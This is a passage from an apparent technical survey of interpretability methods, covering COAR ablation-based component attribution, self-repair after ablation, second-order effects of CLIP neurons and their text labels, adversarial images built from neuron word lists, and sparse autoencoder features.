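$$b + w_B + w_C = 2.5, \quad b + w_C = 0.5, \quad b + w_B = 1.5, \quad b + w_A = 1.5.$$

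The solution is $w_A = 2$, $w_B = 2$, $w_C = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. Three subsets remain for testing:

| Components ablated | Used for | Actual margin | Regression's prediction | Prediction from single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fitting | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B | fitting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A and C | fitting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B and C | fitting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | testing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
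| C | testing | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A, B and C | testing | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The last column comes from leave-one-out ablation, which removes each component separately and adds up the effects. Removing any one component leaves the margin at 2.5, so every component gets a score of zero and the method predicts that removing all three will change nothing. The regression correctly predicts that removing all three will make the network misclassify the image. It is wrong about C, because a sum cannot represent the cap at 3. Its predictions for the three test subsets have a correlation of 0.97 with the actual margins.

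The example mixes subsets of different sizes, whereas COAR ablates the same number of components every time. When that number is fixed, adding a constant to every score and lowering $b$ to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, so the recorded margins determine only the differences between scores. This doesn't affect the test, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

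### Results on three image classifiers

Shah and colleagues applied COAR to three networks:

| Network | Dataset | Components | Ablated in each run | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% (about 231) | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% (1,136) | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% (about 4,147) | 200,000 |

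They compared it with four other ways of scoring components. Besides leave-one-out ablation, they used gradient × parameter, which is like activation × gradient but uses a component's weights instead of its activation. The other two were neuron conductance, the path-averaging method of Dhamdhere and colleagues, and internal influence, which averages gradients along a path in a similar way but treats a layer's output as if it were the network's input. For each method, the prediction for a subset was the sum of the scores of the components left in place. The Shah and colleagues paper reports these average correlations with the actual margins, for unseen subsets of the same size as in the table above:

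| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × parameter | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Neuron conductance | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Internal influence | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A correlation of 0.65 means that COAR's predictions, once rescaled, account for about 42% of the variation in an image's margin across random ablations. Leave-one-out accounts for about 12% on the same network. COAR has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only method fitted to joint ablations of the size used in the test. However, the test subsets were new, so COAR could not have memorised their effects.

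Conductance did much better in the GoogLeNet experiment, but that experiment removed top-ranked filters one at a time, while this one removes hundreds or thousands at random.

COAR gave similar results on other models. Its average correlation was 0.85 for a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10, about 0.7 for a CLIP classifier, and 0.85 for the language model GPT-2 with 2.5% of its components ablated. For a ResNet-50 retrained on chest X-rays, Shah and colleagues predicted the score for an enlarged heart instead of a margin, and the correlation was 0.7.

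They also checked whether the scores depend on setting weights to zero. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they halved the activations of the chosen components instead. These scores were similar to the original ones and also predicted the effect of setting weights to zero. But halving and zeroing push activations in the same direction, so mean-ablation might give different scores.

### Why single removals predict joint removals poorly

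If there are enough runs, a component's score is, apart from a constant shared by all components, a difference between two averages:

$$w_i \approx \text{mean margin with } i \text{ in place} - \text{mean margin with } i \text{ ablated}.$$

The ResNet-50 experiment ablated each filter in about 5,000 of the 100,000 runs, each time together with 1,135 others chosen at random. The score is therefore the filter's average effect in networks with 5% of their filters already removed. Leave-one-out measures the same difference once, with every other filter intact. In the invented example, removing B causes no drop while A and C are in place, but causes a 2-point drop once A is gone.

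The margin also complicates prediction because it depends on the strongest rival class. Removing one filter will rarely change which class that is, but removing a thousand may well change it, and the margin then depends on the filters that affect the new rival.

If interactions cause leave-one-out's errors, its predictions should get worse as more components are ablated, and they did. On ResNet-50, its correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.18 to 0.10 as the share of ablated filters rose from 5% to 7.5% to 10%, while COAR's correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.57 to 0.48. Ablation harms the vision transformer less than the ResNets, which lose a good deal of accuracy when 15% of their components are removed. This may be why leave-one-out did best on the transformer.

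Even for a single image, a filter's COAR score also depends on how much of the network is ablated when the scores are fitted. Scores fitted with 5% of ResNet-50's filters ablated better predict the effects of small ablations, while scores fitted with 10% ablated better predict the effects of large ones.

Language models show a similar difference between single and joint removals. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the five attention heads that matter most for a task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Removing the five heads that did the most damage when removed individually lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 47.9 points. A slower search, which retested all the remaining heads after each removal, found five that lowered it by 55.4 points. For producing swear words, the drops were 59.9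 and 87.5 points.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies backup heads, which take over only after other heads have been removed. The best scores computed on the intact model identified these heads with an AUC of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing each head's effect before and after the main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.941, though in only one model and on one benchmark.

Leave-one-out can still be trusted when the question concerns one neuron, because it removes that neuron and measures the change in output. The result is exact for the chosen image and replacement value. COAR is useful for predicting what happens when many components are removed together.

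### Choosing components to remove

Random subsets are an easy test in one respect, because they resemble the subsets used for fitting. Someone who wants to change a network's behaviour removes a carefully chosen set, and a sum fitted to random subsets could be wrong about it. Shah and colleagues tested this with a procedure that compares a component's scores on a set $T$ of target images with its scores on a set $R$ of reference images:

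$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of $w_i$ over a set. A high $\tau_i$ marks a component that supports the correct answer on the target images much more than elsewhere. Removing the components with the highest values should hurt the targets, and removing those with the lowest should help them.

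The procedure selected eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters when given ten images of chain-link fences as targets and 50 random ImageNet images as references. Removing these filters lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same. Accuracy on sketches of chain-link fences also fell. Removing Bau and colleagues' 20 ski-resort units was less specific, perhaps partly because they chose units only by the damage to the target class, while $\tau_i$ also reflects effects on other images.

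Removing components can also correct errors. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities correctly classified only 47% of blond men, because most blond people in its training data were women. Removing 26 filters raised this to 85% but lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 5%. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 had learned to label any image containing a small blue square "airplane". Removing 25 filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Shah and colleagues used the same approach to make written words less likely to cause errors in CLIP.

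These experiments show that the scores can pick out components with a large and specific effect. They are weaker evidence that COAR predicts the size of the effect, because several of them used a validation set to choose how many components to remove.

The scores can also help describe a filter by its effects. Shah and colleagues looked at the images on which a given ResNet-50 filter scored highest, meaning those where it most supported the correct class. For some filters, these images showed purple flowers, watch faces or glass-shaped objects, but for others they had no single subject in common. Comparing such images with a concept label based on activation could show whether a filter responds to the same things it helps classify.

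### A separate fit for every image

COAR predicts the effect of new ablations on an image for which it already has scores. To get scores for a new image, it must first run the network on that image tens of thousands of times. A concept label is much less precise, but it applies to new images without further runs. The fence experiment shows that averages over a few images can carry over to the rest of a class, but it doesn't predict the effect on each image.

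COAR takes a lot of computation. With 50,000 runs for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the total is 500 million. Shah and colleagues found that using a fifth of the runs on CIFAR-10 lowered the average correlation only from about 0.7 to 0.65. On ImageNet, COAR with a fifth of its runs, or 20,000 per image, still did better than leave-one-out, which needs 22,720 per image for the same network.

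*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids repeated fitting by training one function that produces the scores for any new example. The function scores pieces of a language model's input text rather than internal components. A similar function for filters might make predictions possible for new images, though training it once would take a lot of compute.

Bair and colleagues reduced the computation in another way, by fitting one set of scores for a whole task. They ablated random sets of attention heads, recorded accuracy, and ran a regression with a penalty that pushes most scores to zero. If only $k$ of $N$ heads matter, roughly $k \log(N/k)$ measurements should be enough in theory. For school mathematics, they used 100 measurements to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 48.4 points, about as much as removing the five found by testing all 1,024 heads one at a time.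 For rhyming, removing the heads found with 100 measurements lowered accuracy by 34.5 points, compared with 43.4 for those found by testing heads individually. Each measurement of mathematical ability used 100 problems, so 100 measurements still required about 10,000 answers.

The saving depends on very few heads being important. Two heads accounted for most of the drop in mathematics performance, and the regression's ranking of the other heads often differed from the single-head ranking. It isn't clear that an image classifier's margin depends on so few filters. Bair and colleagues also judged their method by how much damage ablating the selected heads caused, which is a less demanding test than predicting the effects of unseen ablations.

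### Filters, weight rows and neurons

COAR's components don't correspond exactly to neurons. In a ResNet, a normalisation step follows each filter and can turn its zero output into another constant. About two thirds of ResNet-50's filters feed into channels that also receive input through a shortcut connection, which skips the filter, so setting such a filter to zero removes only part of the channel's activity.

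In ViT-B/16, each component is a row of a weight matrix. Of the 82,944 rows, 36,864 compute the hidden values of an MLP, and the rest belong to attention layers or MLP output layers. The reported correlations are averages over ablations that mix all these kinds of component, so they don't measure how well COAR would predict the effect of ablating MLP neurons alone.

### Beyond a sum of separate effects

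*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says COAR is linear because anything more complex would require more computation. Shah and colleagues themselves think a sum may be too simple, because the correlation falls on larger subsets, and they suggest decision trees as one alternative.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ProxySPEX* with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can branch on whether component A is present and then on whether B is, so it can give B a large effect only when A is missing. They used the method to choose which attention heads to prune from Llama-3.1-8B for history questions, working on three groups of three layers. The pruned models kept higher accuracy than those pruned using a linear fit. Interactions, mainly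 between heads in the same layer, made up a larger part of the fitted function in deeper layers.

Butler and colleagues also measured prediction directly, but they masked parts of the input instead of ablating components. On four tasks, including one that masked image patches and caption words for CLIP, the trees predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit. The trees kept improving as the number of masks grew, even after the linear fit had stopped.

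Allowing for interactions does not always help much. When Bair and colleagues looked for the five heads most important for mathematics, their linear method used 300 measurements over all 1,024 heads and found a set whose ablation lowered accuracy by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX used 500 measurements over only 96 heads, and ablating its set lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. The original ProxySPEX experiments had used ten times as many measurements, so this did not test the method at its best. Still, a sum may be good enough to find the most important components even when it predicts the output less accurately.

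*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that additive scores like COAR's miss effects that arise only when several components act together, and expects these effects to matter in networks that classify sprays of particles. In image classifiers, such effects are hard to measure because there are so many combinations of components. Ninety-six attention heads form 4,560 pairs, and the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 form about 258 million. The experiments with ProxySPEX and with Bair and colleagues' method ablated only attention heads, so it is unknown how much including interactions would improve on COAR's correlation of 0.65 for ResNet-50, or how much computation that would take.

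## Following CLIP's neurons through later attention layers

COAR needs a separate fit for every image because most filters affect the class scores through many non-linear steps. CLIP allows a more direct approach because its image and text vectors share a space. Researchers can compare what a neuron adds to the image vector with the text vector for "yacht" or "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues used this comparison to describe neurons by what they add to the output rather than by the images that activate them. The hard part is working out what a neuron in the middle of the network adds.

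### The direct effect is small

Most of the experiments use OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a CLIP model whose image encoder is a 12-layer vision transformer. After the last layer, a matrix $P$ turns the class token (called the CLS token in the counting study) into the image vector. Each attention and MLP layer adds its result to the tokens it receives, so the final class token is the sum of everything the layers added to it.

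Let $p_{n,i}(I)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ on token $i$ of image $I$, with $i = 0$ for the class token. The neuron adds $p_{n,0}(I)\,w^{\text{out}}_n$ to the class token, which contributes

$$p_{n,0}(I)\; P\,w^{\text{out}}_n$$

to the image vector. This is the neuron's direct effect, the quantity behind an analysis known as the logit lens.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had already found that the direct effect of neurons on CLIP's output is small. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), they replaced the direct contributions of all MLP layers with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, but left unchanged what the MLPs pass on to later layers. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about one to three percentage points: from 70.22% to 67.04% in a ViT-B/16, from 75.25% to 74.12% in a ViT-L/14 and from 77.95% to 76.30% in a ViT-H/14.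 Nearly all of the image vector's useful content came directly from the last four attention layers.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head in one of these last layers is easier to study than a neuron because its direct effect is large. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads with texts that match their contributions to the output, and found some that specialise in shapes, colours or locations. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, removing the heads associated with the background raised accuracy from 48% to 73% on the group of images the model had classified least accurately. For these heads, labels based on the output did predict what removal would change.

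### One step further

A neuron can still affect the image vector through those late heads. For the class token, a head computes a weighted sum of all the tokens $z_i$ and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W^h$:

$$\sum_i a^h_i(I)\; W^h z_i.$$

The attention weights $a^h_i(I)$ depend on the image and add up to 1. Since the neuron has already added $p_{n,i}(I)\,w^{\text{out}}_n$ to each token, part of what the head passes on comes from the neuron. Collecting these parts over all heads in all later attention layers, and multiplying by $P$, gives the second-order effect:

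$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_h \Big(\sum_i a^h_i(I)\, p_{n,i}(I)\Big)\; P\,W^h w^{\text{out}}_n.$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, the neuron's activation averaged over the tokens, weighted by the head's attention. The rest is a vector that depends only on the network's parameters, so it is the same for every image.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on the class token, 2 on a patch showing a boat and 1 on a patch showing water. One later head gives these tokens weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so its weighted average of the activations is 1.5. Another head gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, for an average of 0.5. If the neuron's fixed vectors for the two heads are $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4)$, its second-order effect is $(0.3, 0.2)$. The neuron's direct effect is zero because it is inactive on the class token. A patch on which the neuron is strongly active contributes little if the later heads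 give that patch little weight.

CLIP also normalises the tokens before each attention layer and before the final projection. Gandelsman and colleagues include these steps in the formula, using the scale that the intact network computes for the image, and divide the constant terms equally among the neurons. The rescaling changes the lengths of the fixed vectors but not their directions.

### Self-repair

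Ablating the neuron measures its indirect effect, the change in the output through all paths together. Some researchers call this the total effect and use "indirect" for everything except the direct path. Ablation is a problematic measure because later layers change their outputs in response to it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such reactions in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, and replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared every later layer's direct contribution to the score of the most likely next word before and after the replacement. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the reactions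 were strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

In their toy model, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component whose normal value is 1 and $f$ is a backup that is 0 when $x$ has its normal value and 1 otherwise. The direct effect of $x$ is 1, but setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ at 1. A neuron's indirect effect can therefore be zero even when the neuron supplies the whole output in the intact network.

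Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in language models of several families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads. The amount varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the later layers more than made up for the loss. Multiplying an ablation result by a constant therefore can't correct for self-repair.

Gandelsman and colleagues looked for the same problem in CLIP, which neither of these studies covers. They compared two ways of averaging out all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32. To measure the indirect effect, they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages and let the later layers recompute. To measure the second-order effect, they replaced only the neurons' contributions to the final image vector and left everything else as the intact network had computed it.

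| Effect averaged out | ImageNet accuracy afterwards | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The second procedure does 22.7 points more damage. It gives later layers no opportunity to compensate for the removed neurons, so one would expect this gap if they normally compensate. The gap doesn't prove that they do, because it would also appear if later MLP layers ordinarily cancel part of what layer 9 adds. Removing the neurons would then also remove the cancellation, without any later layer compensating.

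The 52.3% figure is the relevant one for predicting an ablation, because it comes from measuring CLIP's accuracy when layer 9's neurons actually lose their information. The second-order effect measures a neuron's role in the intact network, so using it to predict the damage from removing the whole layer would give a considerable overestimate.

The last column of the table shows another advantage of second-order effects. A neuron's effect is a vector that can point in a different direction for each image, and the first principal component is the direction along which these vectors vary most. This component accounts for nearly half of the variation in second-order effects but only 11.0% of the variation in indirect effects, so no single direction describes a neuron's indirect effects well.

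### Fewer than 2% of images

Averaging out the second-order effects one layer at a time showed that layers 8 to 10, counting from 0, matter most in ViT-B/32. These layers come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In ViT-L/14, the largest drop from any one layer was smaller, and the effect was spread over more layers.

Gandelsman and colleagues then tested how many images each neuron matters for. They averaged out the second-order effects again, but left each neuron's effect unchanged on the images where it was largest, as measured by the length of the vector $\phi_n(I)$. Accuracy hardly changed. When they instead averaged out each neuron's effect only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy fell markedly. They concluded that a neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images.

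This seems to contradict the results for ResNet-50 in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, where the 2% of images that most activate a neuron carried only about 10% of its impact on average, and 13.6% in layer 4. But both findings can be true of one neuron. Suppose its effect has size 1 on 2% of images and size 0.13 on all the others. The top 2% then account for

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.13} \approx 13.6\%$$

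of the total, the same share as in layer 4. Yet if a shift of 0.13 is rarely enough to change the winning class, averaging out the effect on the other 98% of images will leave accuracy almost unchanged. The ResNet-50 measure includes changes in the loss, so it counts these small shifts even when the answer stays the same.

Several other differences between the studies have the same effect. The CLIP experiment changed thousands of neurons at once, so small deviations in many directions partly cancel. It also ranked images by the size of the effect, whereas the ResNet-50 study ranked them by activation, which misses images where a moderate activation has a large effect. The ResNet-50 study also used zero-ablation, which spreads the impact more evenly. Neither study applied the other's measure to its own network, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves.

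The images on which neurons have large effects are probably enough to explain most of CLIP's accuracy. But they are not enough to predict what one neuron does on an image where two classes are nearly tied, because even a small effect can change the answer there.

### One direction for each neuron

Layer 9 of ViT-B/32 has two later attention layers with 12 heads each, so a neuron there has up to 24 fixed vectors that the heads can combine differently for every image. In practice a single direction $r_n$ was nearly sufficient. Gandelsman and colleagues computed $r_n$ as the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects and approximated every effect as

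$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n,$$

where $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect and the coefficient $x_n(I)$ depends on the image. Replacing the effects of all neurons in a layer with this approximation caused a negligible drop in accuracy. So although the first principal component misses about half of the variance in layer 9, the missing half matters little for choosing among the ImageNet classes.

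The test used coefficients taken from the neuron's true effect on each image, so it shows that the direction $r_n$ can be fixed in advance, but not that the coefficient can be predicted. For any class name with text vector $t_c$, the product $\langle r_n, t_c\rangle$ plays the same role as the fixed weight between a neuron and a class in the last layer of ResNet-50.

Take an invented neuron whose coefficient on some image is 0.5, and ignore the average effect and the final division by the vector's length:

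| Class name | Alignment with the neuron's direction | Change in the class's score |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| Cabriolet | 0.28 | +0.14 |
| Dog | 0.02 | +0.01 |

The neuron raises CLIP's score for "yacht" by 0.15 and its score for "cabriolet" by almost as much, so it widens the margin between the two by only 0.01. It widens the margin between "yacht" and "dog" by 0.14. If the image shows a yacht, removing this contribution could change CLIP's prediction to "dog" when the scores are close, but would hardly ever change it to "cabriolet". Someone who knew only the label "yacht" could not predict this difference, even though the label seems to fit the neuron.

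### From a direction to a list of words

To describe a neuron in words, Gandelsman and colleagues approximate its direction as a weighted sum of text vectors:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_{n,j}\, t_j,$$

where all but a small number $m$ of the weights $\gamma_{n,j}$ are zero. They draw the texts either from the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for the ImageNet classes. A method called orthogonal matching pursuit chooses among them. It picks the text that best matches the direction, fits a weight and subtracts the result. It then picks the text that best matches the remainder, refits all the weights, and continues until it has $m$ texts.

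For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the four words with the strongest weights are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Its image descriptions mention a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a Bullmastiff's neck folds. The images on which it has its largest effects include cars and boats. The word list for neuron 4 is more uniform, starting with "snowy" and "frost", though "closings" and "advent" follow.

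The published lists show only the first four texts for each neuron, which describe its direction poorly. In the accuracy test, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's direction with a weighted sum of texts, trying between 4 and 128 texts per neuron. Accuracy came close to the original model's only with 128. ViT-B/32's shared space has 512 dimensions, so 128 vectors chosen from 30,000 can probably approximate many meaningless directions too. A control with random directions would show how much of the fit reflects something about the neurons, but the paper doesn't report one.

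The list can also omit a text whose score the neuron strongly affects. Suppose the neuron's direction is $(0.9, 0.4)$ and three texts have the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their alignments with the direction are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.40. The method picks the first text with weight 0.9, which leaves a remainder of $(0, 0.4)$. The third text matches this remainder better than the second does, and adding it with weight 0.4 reproduces the direction exactly. The second text is therefore left off the list, even though the neuron raises its score almost as much as the first text's.

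The signs of the weights also need care. Neuron 974 has positive weights for the words "runners" and "races" but a negative one for the description "Photograph taken during a race". This may be because a principal component has no natural sign. Since $r_n$ and $-r_n$ describe the same line, separate calculations can return either. A later text can also get a negative weight to correct for an earlier one that contributed too much. To predict whether a neuron raises or lowers a particular class's score, it is safer to compute $\langle r_n, t_c\rangle$ directly than to use the list, and to check the sign against the neuron's actual effect on some images.

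### Images that fool the classifier

The strongest evidence that the word lists are informative about CLIP's behaviour comes from an attack. If one neuron pushes the image vector towards two unrelated concepts, adding the first concept to a picture should make CLIP more likely to classify it as the second. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues write on their project page that they found elephants to be linked to "dog", so adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP classify it as "dog" instead of "cat".

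To find such concepts systematically, they start from the difference between two text vectors,

$$v = t_{\text{false}} - t_{\text{true}},$$

where the picture will show the true class and the attack aims for the false one. They select the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions align most strongly with $v$, in either direction. Every word $j$ then gets the score

$$\sum_n \gamma_{n,j}\, \langle v, r_n\rangle,$$

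which is high if the word has a large weight in neurons that favour the false class.

The researchers gave the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, Llama 3, which wrote short picture descriptions containing the true class and as many of the words as possible. Software removed synonyms of the false class from the words and discarded descriptions that named that class. An image generator then made ten pictures for each of ten descriptions, and the researchers removed by hand any picture that showed the false class or didn't show the true one. They ran this process three times for each of five pairs of classes, and CLIP chose between the two class names for each picture.

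The table gives the average number of pictures per 100 that CLIP misclassified. "Dog → deer" means the picture showed a dog and CLIP classified it as a deer.

| Pair | Random neurons | Words similar to $v$ | Indirect effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
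| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The comparison with similar words is the most useful one. It gives the language model the words whose text vectors lie closest to $v$, without looking at any neuron, so it shows what can be achieved with the text encoder alone. The second-order method did better on all five pairs, so its word lists must contain some information about the image encoder. There is little doubt about the advantage for dogs and deer, but it is uncertain for birds and frogs, where the standard deviations over the three repetitions were 4.5 and 2.9, larger than or similar to the difference of 3.

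Most attempts still failed. Apart from dogs and deer, between 92 and 95 of every 100 pictures did not fool CLIP. Some of those failures are due to the tools, since an image generator can leave out objects that the description mentions. The pictures also had to be filtered by hand, because CLIP is not wrong to see a deer in a picture that really contains one. Gandelsman and colleagues do not say whether the person filtering knew which method had produced each picture. With five to eight successes per 100, a few borderline decisions could change the comparison between methods.

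The experiment also tests the word lists of 100 neurons together. A successful picture contains several added objects and changes the activity of many neurons, as the igloo pasted into Mu and Andreas's corridor picture did. Activation patching could test a single neuron's list, but Gandelsman and colleagues did not try it.

### Segmentation

A second application links a neuron's output to what activates it in order to mark the pixels that belong to an object. Gandelsman and colleagues choose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions align most with the class name, positively or negatively. They average these neurons' activations on each patch, rescale the result to between 0 and 1, and label everything above 0.5 as the object.

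| Method | Pixels labelled correctly | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| Late attention heads (the 2023 method) | 76.5% | 58.1% |
| Neurons chosen by second-order effect | 78.1% | 59.0% |

The neurons are chosen only by their effect on the output, so the good result means that neurons which raise or lower a class's score also tend to be active on the object itself, at least when averaged over 200 neurons. The improvement over the attention heads is small. The maps use only activations, so a neuron could help to outline a dog even if ablating it left the score for "dog" unchanged.

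*Where To Look?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about assuming that such maps show influence. It compares how strongly individual tokens in CLIP affect the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" with how well each token's patch overlaps the object's bounding box. Over 100 samples the correlation was only 0.062. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because overlap was scored as intersection over union, which is low for small patches even when they lie inside the box. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores 0.05, and the paper's example of an influential token with little overlap scores 0.049, so that token could be inside the box. The low correlation does fit with the counting study, where tokens passed information to each other before the final layers.

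### Effects on attention and on other neurons

The second-order formula treats the attention weights $a^h_i(I)$ as fixed. But a head computes them by comparing a query from the class token with a key from every other token, and a neuron changes both the query and the keys when it adds to the tokens. It might make a head attend more to the patch with the boat and so strengthen the contributions of all other neurons on that patch. Gandelsman and colleagues leave out this effect, as well as the effects of neurons on later neurons. They suggest that one neuron could stop another from becoming active when both of their concepts appear in a picture. This might be one reason some of the attacks failed.

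A follow-up on another type of CLIP model shows that a neuron's effect through the attention weights can matter. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50x16, a CLIP model whose image encoder is a convolutional network followed by a single attention layer. No MLP or further attention layer comes after that layer, so nothing later can compensate for an ablated neuron. With the attention weights held fixed, the image vector is exactly the sum of the neurons' contributions.

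When Bu and Gandelsman kept only the most important neurons and replaced the contributions of the rest with their averages, accuracy fell. It fell further when they replaced the activations themselves, whereas in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 changing the activations did less harm than changing the contributions. The extra harm presumably comes through the attention weights, the only other path the neurons have. Bu and Gandelsman also zero-ablated neurons one at a time and found fewer than 18 that control how strongly the class token attends to the last image token, which always receives an unusually large share of attention. A word list based on the second-order effect would not capture these neurons' effect on attention.

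So the second-order effect can overestimate the damage from ablation in one network and underestimate it in another, depending on which of the omitted paths dominates.

### One direction is not always enough

RN50x16 also limits the claim that a neuron has one direction. Bu and Gandelsman replaced each neuron's contribution with its projection on a few principal components and measured ImageNet accuracy:

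| Directions kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (original model) | 70.7% |
| One per neuron | 66.9% |
| Two per neuron | 69.0% |
| Four per neuron | 70.0% |
| One per pair of neuron and head | 70.7% |

With one direction per neuron, the model loses nearly four points of accuracy. The formula for $\phi_n$ suggests that this happens because a neuron's effect can change direction from image to image. Each of the layer's 48 heads has its own fixed vector for the neuron, and the heads' attention weights vary separately, so if the vectors point in different directions, the direction of their weighted sum varies too. Within a single head, only the length of the effect can vary, apart from constant terms, and using one direction per neuron-head pair loses no accuracy. This result follows almost directly from the formula, whereas the good fit for whole neurons in ViT-B/32 was an empirical finding about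 that model. In a larger ResNet-based CLIP, using one direction per neuron lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 71.0%.

A neuron-head pair can be more specific than the neuron alone. Bu and Gandelsman describe a neuron whose largest contributions come from pictures of butterflies. Its contributions through one attention head are largest for pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Predicting the effect of removing this neuron would require knowing which heads attend to the butterfly in a given image.

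The neuron-head pairs are no easier to describe in words than neurons are. The text decomposition for the butterfly pair contains "butterfly" but nothing about clothing. For another neuron, whose top images show routers, the leading words are "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond", although its pair with one head gets "routers". The decomposition needed 64 words per pair to exceed the accuracy of the one-direction approximation for neurons. Some pairs also remain polysemantic.

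There are many more pairs than neurons, but most of the accuracy came from a fixed set of 20% of the pairs. Replacing the other 80% with their averages reduced accuracy by only about 5%. Accuracy was nearly 38 points higher when keeping the top 10% of pairs than when keeping the top 10% of neurons.

### Output-based labels outside CLIP

All of these methods depend on CLIP's text encoder. An ordinary classifier such as ResNet-50 has no space in which a neuron's contribution can be compared with an arbitrary word. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to create one by running a classifier on 100,000 ImageNet images and learning a linear map from a layer's activations to CLIP's space. The training pulls an image's mapped activations towards both CLIP's vector for the image and the text vector of the class that the classifier predicted. The map then turns each neuron into a vector,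 and the concepts closest to that vector become the neuron's labels.

Using the predicted class takes the classifier's output into account, including its mistakes, but only through correlation. A linear map trained on activations can't distinguish the two dog neurons from the section on probes, so both could get the label "dog" even though the second has no effect on the output. The second-order effect avoids this problem because it is computed from the weights that follow the neuron, and a weight of zero gives a contribution of zero.

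Shi and colleagues tested the accuracy of their labels on neurons in the final classification layer, where the correct label is the name of the class. However, this is the only layer in which a neuron's activation is itself the class score. The harder cases are hidden neurons, such as neuron 2914 in ViT-B/32, which have no objectively correct label.

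## Attributing CLIP's scores to learned features

Neuron 2914 pushes CLIP's image vector towards motorhomes, yachts and cabriolets at once, so no single label predicts what removing it would do. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses learned features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in an internal state. Each feature is meant to stand for one concept. The paper then estimates how much each feature contributes to the score that CLIP gives a particular image and class name.

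### From neurons to 30,000 features

Dreyer and colleagues take apart the class token as it leaves the last transformer block. Their autoencoder rewrites this state $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where each $\mathbf{v}_j$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $a_j$ is the feature's activation on the image. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is constant, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They trained it on ImageNet's training images with 30,000 features and let only the 64 largest activations differ from zero on any one image.

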